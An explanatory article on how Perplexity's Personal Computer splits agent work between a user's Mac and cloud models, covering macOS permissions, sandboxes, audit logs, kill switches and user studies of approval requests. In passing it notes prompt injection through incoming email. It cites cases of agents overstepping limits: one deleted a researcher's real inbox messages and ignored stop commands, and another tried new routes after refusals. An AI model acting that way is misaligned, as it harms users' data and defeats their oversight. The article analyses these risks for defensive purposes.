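# How Perplexity's Personal Computer divides work between a Mac and the cloud

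## What Personal Computer is and which products it joins

Personal Computer is a program that lets an AI system work with the files and applications on a user's Mac. Perplexity, a San Francisco company that became known for its AI search engine, announced it on 11 March 2026 at Ask 2026, the company's first developer conference. Perplexity intended the program to run day and night on a Mac mini, Apple's small desktop computer, so that work could continue while the owner was away. The AI models that decided what to do with the files and applications ran in the cloud, through a Perplexity product launched two weeks earlier. This division between the Mac and the cloud determines how powerful a Mac the user needs and which data has to leave it.

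Suppose a shop owner wants to compare a price list saved on a Mac with the prices on competitors' websites. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task like this in several steps by using tools, files and applications. It opens the list, visits the websites and builds a table, whereas a simple chatbot would only answer a question. The *orchestrator* is the model, and the software around it, that plans the comparison, assigns the steps and combines the results. A *sub-agent* is an agent that receives one of those steps, such as checking a single competitor's site.

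The models can run on the Mac or in the cloud. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable available, and its maker or a cloud provider usually runs it in a data centre. A *local model* runs on the user's own machine, which limits its size but lets the price list stay on that machine.

A *session* is the logged-in state that lets a browser or app act in an account without a new login. If the shop owner logged in to a supplier's site this morning, a program that controls the browser can look up trade prices there without having the password. With the user's authorisation, a *connector* links Perplexity directly to an account on a service such as Gmail or Slack. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits what the code and files inside it can affect, so a faulty script for the price table does not harm the owner's other documents.

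### Three products with similar names

*Perplexity Computer* is the cloud agent, released in late February 2026. *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* (Goldman, 2026) describes it as a tool that takes on research, writing or coding and may work for hours or even months. Its orchestrator divides a task among sub-agents that draw on about twenty models from several companies. Each task runs in an isolated environment with a file system, a browser and links to other tools, according to AlternativeTo's *Perplexity launches Computer as general-purpose AI agent platform with model selection*. This environment is roughly a rented computer, which partly explains the name, and a user can have several running at once. The cloud agent can work on a document that somebody uploads or keeps in a connected service, but it can't reach a folder on a Mac at home.

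The *Comet Assistant* is the agent in Comet, the web browser Perplexity released in 2025. It reads and operates web pages. With Comet, Personal Computer can operate web-based tools directly, as MacRumors reported in *Perplexity's New Mac App Brings Personal Computer to Pro Users*. This is useful for the many sites that have no connector.

Personal Computer connects both of these to the Mac. Perplexity's Beejoli Shah, quoted in MacTech's *Personal Computer now available to all users on macOS* (2026), said that it gives the cloud agent "access to the local environment where work happens". AlternativeTo's *Perplexity launches Personal Computer* describes a digital proxy through which Perplexity Computer and the Comet Assistant can act on the machine. Neowin's *Perplexity launches Personal Computer* (2026) instead counted it as the company's second AI assistant, after Perplexity Computer. Shah's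 account fits better, because the same agent still plans the work and the program on the Mac lets it act there too.

Personal Computer is software. The Next Web's *Perplexity turns your Mac mini into a 24/7 AI agent* (2026) states explicitly that Perplexity manufactures no device and that users supply the Mac mini themselves. The name also suggests a machine, and some coverage encouraged that reading, such as AlternativeTo's summary, which describes the product as combining "the power of a persistent Mac mini" with local access, as if the computer were included.

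### Who did what in March 2026

The design that Perplexity announced in March had these parts:

| Part | Where it was | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Files, native apps and logged-in sessions | The user's Mac mini | Provided the material for a task and the accounts to act in |
| Personal Computer software | The user's Mac mini, running continuously | Gave Perplexity's agents access to those files, apps and sessions |
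| Comet Assistant | The Comet browser | Read and operated web pages |
| Perplexity Computer, with its orchestrator and sub-agents | Perplexity's servers | Planned the task, did most of the reasoning and combined the results |
| Connectors | Between Perplexity and services such as Gmail or Slack | Carried data and actions to and from those services |
| Remote control | Any device the user had to hand | Let the user start and manage tasks from elsewhere |

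"Perplexity's servers" is shorthand here, because most of the frontier models belong to other companies, including Anthropic and Google, and may run in those companies' data centres.

In the shop owner's case, the request might come from a phone. It goes to the orchestrator in the cloud, which makes a plan that includes reading the price list and checking the competitors' sites. The software on the Mac mini finds and opens the list. The model that compares the prices runs in a data centre, so at least the relevant part of the list has to be sent there, even if the file itself stays on the Mac's disk. The finished table then comes back to the Mac. A user who heard that Personal Computer works "locally" could easily not realise that the prices leave the Mac.

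Perplexity's announcement, as quoted by Hall in *Perplexity’s Personal Computer is a cloud-based AI agent running on Mac mini*, promised "an always on, local merge with Perplexity Computer", which did not make clear where the processing happens. Hall's title is also a little puzzling unless the reader knows that the program runs on the Mac and the models run in the cloud. Later reports are clearer. MacRumors wrote in May that Personal Computer processes intense tasks on Perplexity's servers, so the user doesn't need a high-performance Mac. In September, MacStories' *Perplexity Introduces ‘Hybrid Compute’ for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs* described the AI processing up to then as "primarily cloud-based". Both descriptions allow for some lighter processing on the Mac, but neither report identifies any.

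When Personal Computer came out in April, it ran on any Mac with macOS 14 Sonoma or later, according to MacRumors' *Perplexity Launches Personal Computer for Mac*. Perplexity still recommended a Mac mini because it can stay on around the clock. A laptop could do the same work, but it would pause whenever somebody closed the lid. Cult of Mac's earlier report on the announcement said Personal Computer was designed for a Mac mini with the maximum memory, probably 64 gigabytes, but noted that Perplexity had not confirmed the hardware. That much memory would make sense for a machine that runs large models itself.

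### OpenClaw and the spare Mac mini

People were setting aside Mac minis for agents before Perplexity offered a product for this. Much of the enthusiasm came from OpenClaw, a free and open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 under another name. Its users send instructions through messaging apps, and the agent uses a language model to carry them out. Goldman noted that people often give such tools their own computer, such as a Mac mini, with broad access to its files and settings. A separate machine can stay on all night, and if the agent deletes the wrong folder, that folder is not on the owner's main computer.

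Cult of Mac called the Mac mini an unofficial standard for AI work among hobbyists and businesses, and attributed its popularity to the speed and low power consumption of Apple's chips, which suit local models. Those advantages mattered less to Perplexity because, in March, Personal Computer left the heavy reasoning to the cloud and needed the mini mainly as a host that was always on and had the user's files.

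TechRadar's *'AI is the Computer'* called Personal Computer Perplexity's answer to OpenClaw, and heise online's *Perplexity builds "Personal Computer" based on Mac mini* pointed out that users can control both remotely. In both, an agent works on a computer while its owner sends it messages from a phone, but the two differ in where the program that directs the task runs. OpenClaw runs it on the user's machine, and the user has to set it up. Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, told Goldman that this had taken the company's own engineers a long time. Personal Computer, as announced, ran the program on Perplexity's servers, and the company managed it in return for a subscription.

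Goldman reports that in that interview Srinivas also compared tools like OpenClaw to malware, because an agent with broad access to a local machine can so easily damage data or expose sensitive information. He considered Perplexity Computer safer because it ran remotely in a locked-down environment. Two weeks later Perplexity announced Personal Computer, which opened the user's files, apps and sessions to that same cloud agent. The company could reply that Personal Computer had more safeguards than the tools Srinivas had criticised, including approvals for sensitive actions, a log and a kill switch. Still, it gave up the separation between the agent and the user's own machine, on which much of the February case for the cloud had rested.

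Microsoft has since described a version of OpenClaw for Windows whose components run in a contained environment. Apple's *Mac mini* page, which advertises models with M6 and M5 Pro chips, now lists Perplexity Personal Computer among the tools buyers can use to create their own agents.

### Releases from April to November 2026

Perplexity sent early invitations to Personal Computer at the start of April and released it on 16 April to subscribers of Max, its $200-a-month plan (TestingCatalog, *Perplexity released Personal Computer to all Max subscribers*, 2026). Pro and Enterprise customers got it on 7 May, along with a new Mac app. In early June the company announced a Windows version and a hybrid plan in which a local model would decide which parts of a task stay on the device, according to Riethmüller's *Perplexity brings AI agent "Personal Computer" to Windows*. The Windows version was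 released on 28 July (SiliconANGLE, *Perplexity brings its Personal Computer AI agent to Windows*, 28 July 2026). Portable Computer, an on-device version of the agent for desktops with Nvidia chips, followed on 25 August (Deutscher, *Perplexity AI launches Portable Computer on-device AI agent*, 2026). Hybrid Compute, which lets sensitive steps of a cloud task run on the user's machine, came to the Mac on 1 September (Hall, *Perplexity launches privacy-minded 'hybrid compute' AI feature for Mac*, 1 September 2026). Local-first mode, which puts both the model and the agent on the Mac, arrived on 20 October.

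Perplexity's product names became easier to confuse over time. Deutscher's article once uses "Personal Computer" for Portable Computer, which is not a Mac product. Portable Computer started on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, and had reached Windows PCs with Nvidia graphics cards by mid-September, according to Geekzone's *Perplexity portable computer is now available on Windows* (2026). The meaning of "Computer" on its own has also broadened. In February it meant an agent in the cloud, but by October Hall (2026) had written in *Perplexity’s Computer can now run entirely on your Mac, even offline* that Computer works entirely on the device.

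*Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents* (Voorhees, 2026) explains that customers using the Mac app can still start a task in the cloud with frontier models, much as they could under the March arrangement. They can now also start it on the Mac and turn to the cloud when the local model isn't enough.

Local-first mode appears to be the latest change to what runs on the Mac. In November Perplexity launched Teammates, a research preview of agents that keep an ongoing role, such as monitoring bug reports, rather than stopping after one task. Teammates builds on Perplexity Computer and is available on the web to individual Max subscribers (Sugue, 2026, *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users*). Each teammate works on an isolated computer with its own desktop and browser session, so the user's Mac does not host it.

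## What the software on the Mac can reach and what limits it

Unlike Teammates, Personal Computer works on a Mac that holds its owner's files, mail and accounts, so its usefulness and risk both depend on how much of that Mac the owner lets it access.

### From the request to the file

The user presses both Command keys on the Mac and types or speaks a request. The program also suggests quick actions based on which apps are open, according to Gadget Hacks. In Perplexity's own example, the user opens the shortcut in Apple's Notes app and asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The agent then works across local files, iMessage, email, connected apps and the open web, according to the company's description, quoted in Thurrott's *Perplexity Releases Personal Computer for Mac*. Since the user named none of these, what the agent can access depends much more on the permissions it already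 has than on the wording of the request.

AppleInsider (2026) reported that a task can also be started on an iPhone and continued on the Mac, and that sensitive actions require two-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone. heise online's *Perplexity Personal Computer for Mac now testable* differed slightly, saying that Perplexity wants access to a connected smartphone to confirm two-factor queries. It called this probably the most dangerous step of the setup. It is unclear whether the phone confirms only Perplexity's own checks or also those of other services. Either way, a thief who gets hold of the unlocked phone has both the remote control and the second proof of identity.

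Once a request arrives, the software on the Mac can search folders, open files, rename them and change their contents. Reading a file can expose information, because most of the models run in the cloud, and changing a file can damage the only copy. AppleInsider said the main difference from most AI tools was that the agent can change data as well as summarise it, especially since it can do this in several apps without the user stepping in at every stage.

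Those apps include Mail, Calendar, Messages and Notes. A program can operate an app by sending commands through the app's scripting interface, if it has one, or by using its windows and buttons as a person would. heise online reports that Personal Computer takes over the graphical interface, and MacRumors reports that it can see active apps and work across any Mac app, which suggests that it at least sometimes uses the windows and buttons. The coverage does not show which method it uses for Mail or Messages. Either way, a reply that the agent sends from Mail comes from the shop owner's address and looks to the recipient like any other message from the shop.

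### The permissions that macOS requires

macOS keeps apps out of many folders, and stops them from controlling other apps, until the user allows it under Privacy & Security in System Settings. According to heise online, the setup of Personal Computer asks for the Accessibility permission and lets the user choose folders. A setup guide from Times of AI, a minor site, also tells users to grant Full Disk Access. An agent that looks at the screen usually needs one more permission: OpenAI's *Computer Use*, which documents a comparable feature of the company's agent Codex, lists Screen Recording next to Accessibility.

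| Permission | What it opens to an app | Evidence that Personal Computer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Running scripts and system commands to control the Mac | heise online and Times of AI both include it in the setup |
| Files and Folders | Files in particular locations | heise online reports a choice of folders |
| Full Disk Access | All files, including data from Mail, Messages, Safari and Home, Time Machine backups and some administrative settings | Times of AI tells users to turn it on |
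| Screen Recording | Whatever is on the screen | Unconfirmed, but OpenAI requires it for Codex |

Full Disk Access exposes the most data. It covers Messages, so the agent can read any texts that arrive on the Mac, including the login codes that many services send.

The Accessibility permission gives an app the most power to act. Apple says it lets apps run scripts and system commands. An app with this permission can also control other apps, which have their own access. An agent that can't open a folder directly might still reach it through Finder, the Mac's file browser.

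This makes the choice of folders less reassuring than it sounds. If the user grants access only to the Downloads folder, macOS blocks direct access to the rest of the disk. If the user also grants Full Disk Access, macOS no longer does this, and only Perplexity's own software limits access to the chosen folders. That limit may work well, but the user has to trust Perplexity to enforce it. It is unclear from the two setup accounts which arrangement applies, and it may differ between users.

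*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, argues that software should have only the permissions its task requires, and that the surrounding system should enforce this and treat the AI model as untrusted. The paper also explains that this is difficult with agents. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the necessary permissions in advance, but an agent's task changes with each request. Sorting the Downloads folder requires access to that folder alone, while working through a to-do list could require access to almost anything, and a user who dislikes interruptions will be tempted to grant every permission at the start.

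### What continuous running adds

Personal Computer stays active in the background, and AppleInsider describes the Mac as a host for processes that can resume without a relaunch. Gadget Hacks adds that the agent monitors triggers and continues work while the user is away. A trigger is an event that starts work without a new request, such as an email arriving or a scheduled time. The shop owner might want a price comparison every Monday at six, or an answer to every supplier who writes. heise online lists replies to incoming messages and emails among Perplexity's examples. A stranger's email can then set the agent to work while nobody is watching, and that email could contain a prompt injection, which is text that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction from its user.

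For all this to work, the Mac has to stay powered, awake and online, with the user logged in. The lock screen is probably also an obstacle for Personal Computer, though the coverage does not explain how the product handles it. OpenAI says its Codex can operate desktop apps on a locked Mac only if the user turns on a separate setting, which installs a plug-in that takes part in unlocking. Leaving the Mac unlocked gives anybody in the room at least as much access as the agent has.

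These requirements explain why Perplexity recommends a Mac mini, although any desktop Mac that stays awake would work. Using a second machine also keeps the agent from taking over windows on the computer where the owner is working, and lets the owner decide which files and accounts to put on it. Minis were in short supply in May, which Thurrott's *Perplexity’s Personal Computer is Now Available for All Mac Users* attributed partly to the growing interest in agents of this kind.

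Continuous running also conflicts with asking for permission. HotHardware's *Perplexity’s Personal Computer AI Agent Is Now Available to All Mac Users* describes a system that runs quietly until it needs the user to approve or decide something. If that happens overnight, the task waits until morning unless the user answers on a phone, half asleep. Requiring fewer approvals would let the system do more overnight, but with less supervision.

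### Where the sandbox is

Engadget's *Perplexity brings its Personal Computer AI assistant to Mac* reported that Perplexity promised in April that Personal Computer would create files in a secure sandbox, which could suggest a closed-off area on the Mac's disk. MacDailyNews (2026) described the sandbox more broadly as the place where the system handles files, which might include the user's existing files.

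Perplexity was more specific in May, when a statement quoted by Thurrott referred to a "secure development sandbox on Perplexity servers". MacTech also describes a cloud sandbox for planning and heavier tasks. Perplexity's own wording is the best evidence, so the May version's sandbox was in the cloud. There could have been a second one on the Mac, but none of these reports describes it.

The location matters because a sandbox protects only what is outside it. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a sandbox for coding agents on Macs and distinguishes two boundaries. The boundary between the sandbox and its host machine protects the host from malware and damage to its files, while the one between the sandbox and the outside network keeps data inside from leaking out. With a sandbox in the cloud, a faulty script for the price table runs on Perplexity's server and can't harm the Mac directly.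 But when the agent renames files in the owner's real Downloads folder or presses Send in Mail, it acts outside that sandbox.

A sandbox on the Mac would not remove this problem entirely. SideKernel is designed to protect the parts of the disk that the user has not shared with it, so an agent inside can still change a shared folder. For example, the agent can sort the Downloads folder only if the user shares it.

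Perplexity has since put a sandbox on the user's machine in Portable Computer, its agent for desktops with Nvidia chips. Tom's Guide's *Perplexity's new local-first AI runs on your PC* said the sandbox partly separates the agent from the rest of the machine, but its reviewer still wanted to know exactly what the AI could access and how the permissions worked. Perplexity's May description of the Mac version raises the same questions.

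### The audit trail and the kill switch

Perplexity promised a full audit trail of what the agent did in every session. The shop owner could use it to find out where a file went or which supplier received a message. The trail does not prevent any action by itself, and its value depends on what produces it. If separate software records each action as it happens, the record stays accurate even when the model misdescribes its own work. If the model writes a summary instead, the summary may repeat the model's mistake. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental monitor of the first kind, which captures the calls the agent actually makes and never relies on the agent's account of them. The coverage of Personal Computer does not specify which kind of record Perplexity keeps.

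TechRadar describes the kill switch as an immediate shutdown in case the agent goes rogue. This should be more reliable than telling an agent to stop, because a switch that ends the program works whether or not the model follows instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts an incident in which a safety researcher instructed an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to.

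To stop Personal Computer completely, the switch would have to end the task in the cloud as well as the software on the Mac, and it isn't clear how it does this. Someone also has to notice a problem in time to use the switch, which is unlikely when a task runs overnight.

### Sorting a folder and sending an email

Perplexity also describes the agent's actions as "auditable and reversible". heise online remarked that tests would have to show how this works in practice. Two of the tasks that Perplexity advertises differ greatly in this respect.

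If the agent renames 300 files from the Downloads folder and sorts them into project folders, software can reverse the changes as long as the audit trail records each file's old name and location. Deletions can be harder to reverse. A file in the Trash is easy to restore, but one that the agent has permanently erased or overwritten can be recovered only if an earlier copy exists. Time Machine, the Mac's built-in backup system, may have one. But Full Disk Access also covers data from Time Machine backups, so a cautious owner would keep another copy that the agent's Mac can't reach.

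If the agent emails the price list to the wrong supplier, Mail can hold the message back for a few seconds after somebody presses Send. After that, the supplier has the prices. The agent can send an apology, but deleting the copy in the Sent folder won't take the prices back. The same goes for a text message. A calendar entry can be partly undone, because the owner can delete it, but the guests may already have read the invitation.

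"Reversible" plausibly describes most file sorting, but it is wrong for delivered email, where any protection has to come before the message is sent. Perplexity may have meant only changes to local files, or may rely on the user to check a message before it goes out.

### What approval depends on

Personal Computer lets users approve sensitive actions before the agent performs them, according to eWeek's *Beyond Search*. AppleInsider says only that actions "can require approval". The reports do not define a sensitive action. Payments, deletions and outgoing messages probably count. It is less clear whether reading a private conversation does, although its contents may then go to a model in a data centre.

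If the model decides which actions are sensitive, the safeguard depends on the component it is meant to check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends a separate component that checks every request against fixed rules and cannot be bypassed. The paper also warns that users are a weak point, since they may misunderstand a permission request and approve something harmful.

Refusing a request may not be enough to limit an agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee described refusing several requests from an agent, which then tried a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit. The paper also suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. By that standard, Personal Computer should warn the user more strongly or ask for an extra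 confirmation before sending an email, which is harder to undo than renaming a file.

### How carefully people read approval requests

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, ran the largest of the recent experiments. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid professional testers answered permission requests while working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

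The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also published the result to promote an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But its figures from ordinary use are consistent with the result, since users approve 97% of individual requests in Claude Code. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they examine a whole plan more closely than its individual steps.

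Yan studied people much more like Perplexity's intended customers. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 had to allow or refuse every action and allowed 40.3% of the excessive ones. That figure includes a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed and many people would welcome. Without the call, the rate is about 32%. Twelve of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

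Another group in the same study set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent then asked about an excessive action, they allowed it 66.8% of the time. This group saw about 11 requests each instead of 18, so fewer interruptions did not make them stricter. Part of the difference may arise because people who had chosen "never" for a category were no longer asked about it. Still, Perplexity can't assume users will read requests carefully just because it limits them to sensitive actions.

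The content of the request makes a difference as well. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions. In one scenario the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send a file to that auditor, which looks fine, but several steps earlier it had filled the file with the raw invoices. Four groups of 20 people saw different amounts of information:

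| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

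Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. It is uncertain whether arranging those facts helped further, because the estimated difference between the last two groups ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The better requests also took about twice as long to answer as the short description, which matters for a person with dozens of them. Even with the best version, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

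Approval requests can protect files less well when they are frequent or hard to understand. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), weaknesses in user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports of file problems with agents. In 80 of them, users had switched on a mode that allows everything, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, someone who approves a command to run a setup script also approves whatever code is inside the script.

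Watching the agent work, instead of just answering its requests, has mixed results. In the experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites. The sites contained dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. Hossain and colleagues report that oversight helped people avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and took more mental effort. Few people will keep up that effort all day, because they bought the agent to save time.

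None of these experiments tested Personal Computer, and its requests may be better than those in the studies. For the misdirected email, a good request would show the recipient, the attachment and where its contents came from. A request that only reads "Send email?" would probably not help much.

### The comparison with malware

In February, Srinivas compared tools like OpenClaw to malware because of their access, which Goldman lists as files, passwords and settings. Personal Computer can reach the owner's files as far as the permissions allow. Logged-in sessions serve much the same purpose as passwords, and Full Disk Access would also open some administrative settings. The objection that Perplexity later took similar access is therefore largely correct.

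Perplexity responds by pointing to its safeguards. According to eWeek, the company claims more fail-safes and audit tools than other agents have. In the statement quoted by Engadget, it said the system should feel like a team the user manages, "not a rogue employee with keys to your most important data". The safeguards do distinguish Personal Computer from malware, which hides from the computer's owner and resists removal. Personal Computer keeps a log, asks before sensitive actions and has an off switch. But people also install OpenClaw knowingly, so if consent and good intentions are enough to avoid the malware label, the label doesn't fit OpenClaw either. The complaint was that data could be damaged or exposed, and both can happen without bad intent.

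The safeguards help limit damage, at least to files that the owner can restore. They help much less against leaks. A log can show that the price list went to the wrong supplier, but only afterwards. The route through Perplexity's cloud, which Cult of Mac questioned in March, adds another place where the prices could leak. An OpenClaw user could avoid that second risk by using a local model.

The claim that Personal Computer has more safeguards than other agents would need a side-by-side test. Approvals are now common. Codex, for example, asks for permission to use an app and may ask again before a sensitive or disruptive action. Perplexity has a better case on setup, since it can choose sensible defaults that an OpenClaw user would have to work out alone. Srinivas wanted the cloud agent to be so simple that "even your mom" could delegate tasks to it. If Personal Computer attracts the same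 customers, many of the people who approve its actions will have no technical background, like the participants in Yan's study.

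## How the cloud plans a task and divides it among models

Before the software on the Mac opens a file, a model in the cloud must work out which file the task needs and what to do with it. Perplexity has described much of this planning in launch material and release notes. It has published less about what happens when a step fails or a result is wrong, so the best guide there is how comparable agents work. This section covers tasks that start in the cloud, as every Personal Computer task on the Mac did until October 2026.

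### Planning, delegating and combining

Suppose the shop owner asks for a comparison with five competitors, a chart and a one-page summary. According to the launch description in The Tech Outlook's *Perplexity introduces Perplexity Computer*, sub-agents can search the web, process data, write documents or call connected services, and several can run at once. One might collect the competitors' prices while another cleans up the shop's own list. The chart can't be made until both are done, so extra sub-agents speed up only the parts that don't depend on each other.

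Since May 2026, Computer has drafted a plan before a long or expensive task and waited for the user to approve it, according to Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's changelog. The shop owner can drop two competitors from the plan before any sub-agent starts. People may catch more problems when reviewing the plan than when answering later approval requests, because the plan shows the whole task at once and, judging by Claude Code, users examine plans more closely.

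While the task runs, the user can stop a single sub-agent or give it a new instruction. Computer can also pause to ask the user something. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Jeremy Yang of Harvard summarises a study of Perplexity's usage data that he wrote with three Perplexity employees. In the study, 38% of Computer sessions paused for the user at least once, most often for an approval (24.2% of sessions) or an open question (16.9%). Users stopped 3.7% of Computer sessions, about the same rate as for much shorter searches. Yang takes this as a sign that people trust the agent to finish, though some may have stepped away while it ran.

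Code runs in the cloud sandbox. VentureBeat (2026) reported that each session has its own Firecracker virtual machine, software that behaves like a separate computer and keeps one customer's session away from another's data. A sub-agent can write a script there to match product names and calculate the price differences. Computer also uses code to search the web. A model writes a short program that runs many searches, removes duplicates and ranks the remaining results. In August Perplexity announced that two rounds of improvements had raised the "execution reliability" of this method from 81.9% to 92.6%. Perplexity did not define the term in the announcement, but if it means the share of programs that run without an error, about one in 14 still failed.

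What Computer does after such a failure has to be inferred. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) analyses the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and limits. Its example is a research agent that saves its progress after each stage, retries failed page requests and stops when it reaches a time limit. Computer probably does something similar, since a task that runs for hours would otherwise have to start again after every fault.

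It is unclear whether the orchestrator always checks a sub-agent's work before using it. The research agent in that paper automatically checks that the pages it cites support its conclusions, but Perplexity offers comparable checks mostly as features the user chooses. Check Sources compares the claims in an answer with the cited pages, and Final Pass, for Enterprise customers, reviews a document for contradictions and factual errors.

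The orchestrator then combines the results, a step that Perplexity does describe. Unchecked mistakes can easily remain in the combined result. If one sub-agent copied a competitor's prices without sales tax and another copied prices that included it, the price comparison in the finished table would be wrong even though the table looked tidy.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Computer summarises the older parts of a long conversation and continues from the summary. Since November it has done this in the background, which Perplexity says has cut the resulting pauses by 94%. A summary can leave out a detail that matters later, such as the shop owner's early remark that one competitor sells in packs of six.

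### Which models do the work

VentureBeat reported these assignments when Perplexity launched Computer in February 2026:

| Job | Model | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration, main reasoning and coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| Deep research | Gemini | Google |
| Quick, light tasks | Grok | xAI |
| Finding details in very long inputs, and wide web searches | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI |
| Images | Nano Banana | Google |
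| Video | Veo 3.1 | Google |

These are only six of the 19 models the company counted. *What is Perplexity Computer and should I use it?* (2026), by Restrepo Innovations, a small firm that uses the product daily, also lists Sonar, which retrieves information. The system also includes Chinese open models, which anybody can download and run. Perplexity retrains them, partly to remove what its executives called state propaganda, and runs them in its own data centres in the United States.

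By March the usual figure was 20 models. Perplexity's release notes of 13 March use both "20" and "20+", and VentureBeat wrote "approximately 20". Nobody published a list showing which model was new, so the change may be a small addition or just rounding. Perplexity had said from the start that the selection would change.

It has changed a lot since then, as the release notes show:

| Month in 2026 | Change |
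|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.7 became the default orchestrator, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as alternatives |
| May | GPT-5.5 began to replace it as the default for Pro and Max subscribers |
| July | Claude Fable 5 became available as an orchestrator, and users could switch orchestrators during a task |
| August | GPT-5.6 Terra became the default for sub-agents, and GPT-5.6 Luna the main model for scheduled tasks |
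| September | GPT-6 Astra became available to eligible subscribers for tasks and supporting agents |
| October | GPT-6.1 Sol took over tasks at the lowest effort setting |

In February, users could already assign subtasks to particular models. Since September, most users have had a simpler choice of four effort levels: Light, Standard, High and Ultra. Perplexity then selects the model and how much reasoning it does, while a Custom setting leaves both to the user. The release notes name the model only for Light, so a user who picks High doesn't necessarily know which company's model will plan the work.

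Another feature, Model Council, asks two to eight models the same question and compares their answers to find disagreements, instead of dividing the work among them as the ordinary system does.

The August change fits poorly with Perplexity's original argument for Computer, that different jobs need different models. Sub-agents share one default model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so the one that collects the prices and the one that drafts the summary will both run on it unless the user or the system overrides the default. Images and video still need their own models. Perplexity may often override the default, but it has not published how often.

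Dividing a task among models can also spread its data among companies. If a Gemini model researches the competitors and a Claude model compares the prices, the shop's list might go to Anthropic alone or to Google as well, depending on what the orchestrator passes to each sub-agent. Perplexity does not explain in its release notes how the orchestrator decides this. An owner worried about this could use Custom to pick an open model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Perplexity offers on servers in the United States.

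### When Computer uses a connector

The March 2026 release notes put the number of ready-made connectors at more than 400, as did heise online's *Perplexity AI* at launch. VentureBeat's March report mentions only "100-plus integrations", perhaps because it counted something narrower.

Users can add their own connectors for services that don't have one through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools. Since July, they have also been able to save a service's API key. Computer can use the key, but the system keeps it out of the sandbox, so a malicious script there should not be able to steal it.

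Perplexity has not published a rule for choosing between a connector and the browser. The system probably uses a connector where one exists and the user has authorised it, and the browser for everything else. A connector returns structured data and keeps working when a website changes its layout. An agent that uses the screen has to look at the page, click, and look again, which takes time. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of agents that operate a computer this way, one agent took an average of 127 seconds per task at its low reasoning setting. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with human workers and found that the agents overwhelmingly wrote programs to do their tasks, even in fields such as design, which suggests that agents tend to avoid the screen.

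For the shop owner's request, Computer could find a supplier's latest offer through the Gmail connector and look up competitors' public prices with a web search. It would need Comet for a trade site that requires a login and has no connector.

Only 7.9% of sessions in Yang's data from late February to late May 2026 used a connector, although those sessions made 15 connector calls on average. The 7.9% figure probably understates normal use, because the data cover only requests that people had also typed into Perplexity's search product. People are less likely to do that when they want an agent to update a sales database, for example.

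Since August, users have been able to set individual connector actions to "Always ask". When asked, they can approve the action once or for the rest of the conversation. Recurring tasks inherit the conversation-wide approval, which is convenient for a weekly report. However, a shop owner who gives this approval for outgoing email one Monday may also be allowing the task to send emails that nobody has read every Monday after that.

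### Whether a task needs many models

Perplexity argues that models are becoming more specialised, so a system that can use all of them will do better than any single one. At a press briefing in February, its executives said that Claude was best at software engineering, Gemini at writing and GPT-5.2 at searching long documents and the web. One executive called Claude Opus 4.6 "a terrible writer", even though Computer relied on that model to plan the work and combine the results. The Decoder called the argument convenient for a company that builds on other companies' models, but said this doesn't make it wrong.

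The company's main evidence is usage data. In January 2025, two models handled more than 90% of enterprise tasks on Perplexity, but by December no model handled more than 25%. Goldman also reports that, according to Srinivas, more than half of the company's enterprise users choose several models within one working day.

These figures show that customers used more models, but not that they got better results. The executives attributed part of the shift to Perplexity's automatic routing, so the data partly reflect the company's decisions. A new model also appeared every 17.5 days on average in 2025, so curiosity alone would have spread usage out even if all the models had been equally good. Even with no model's share above 25%, two companies could still dominate the market, because each sells several models.

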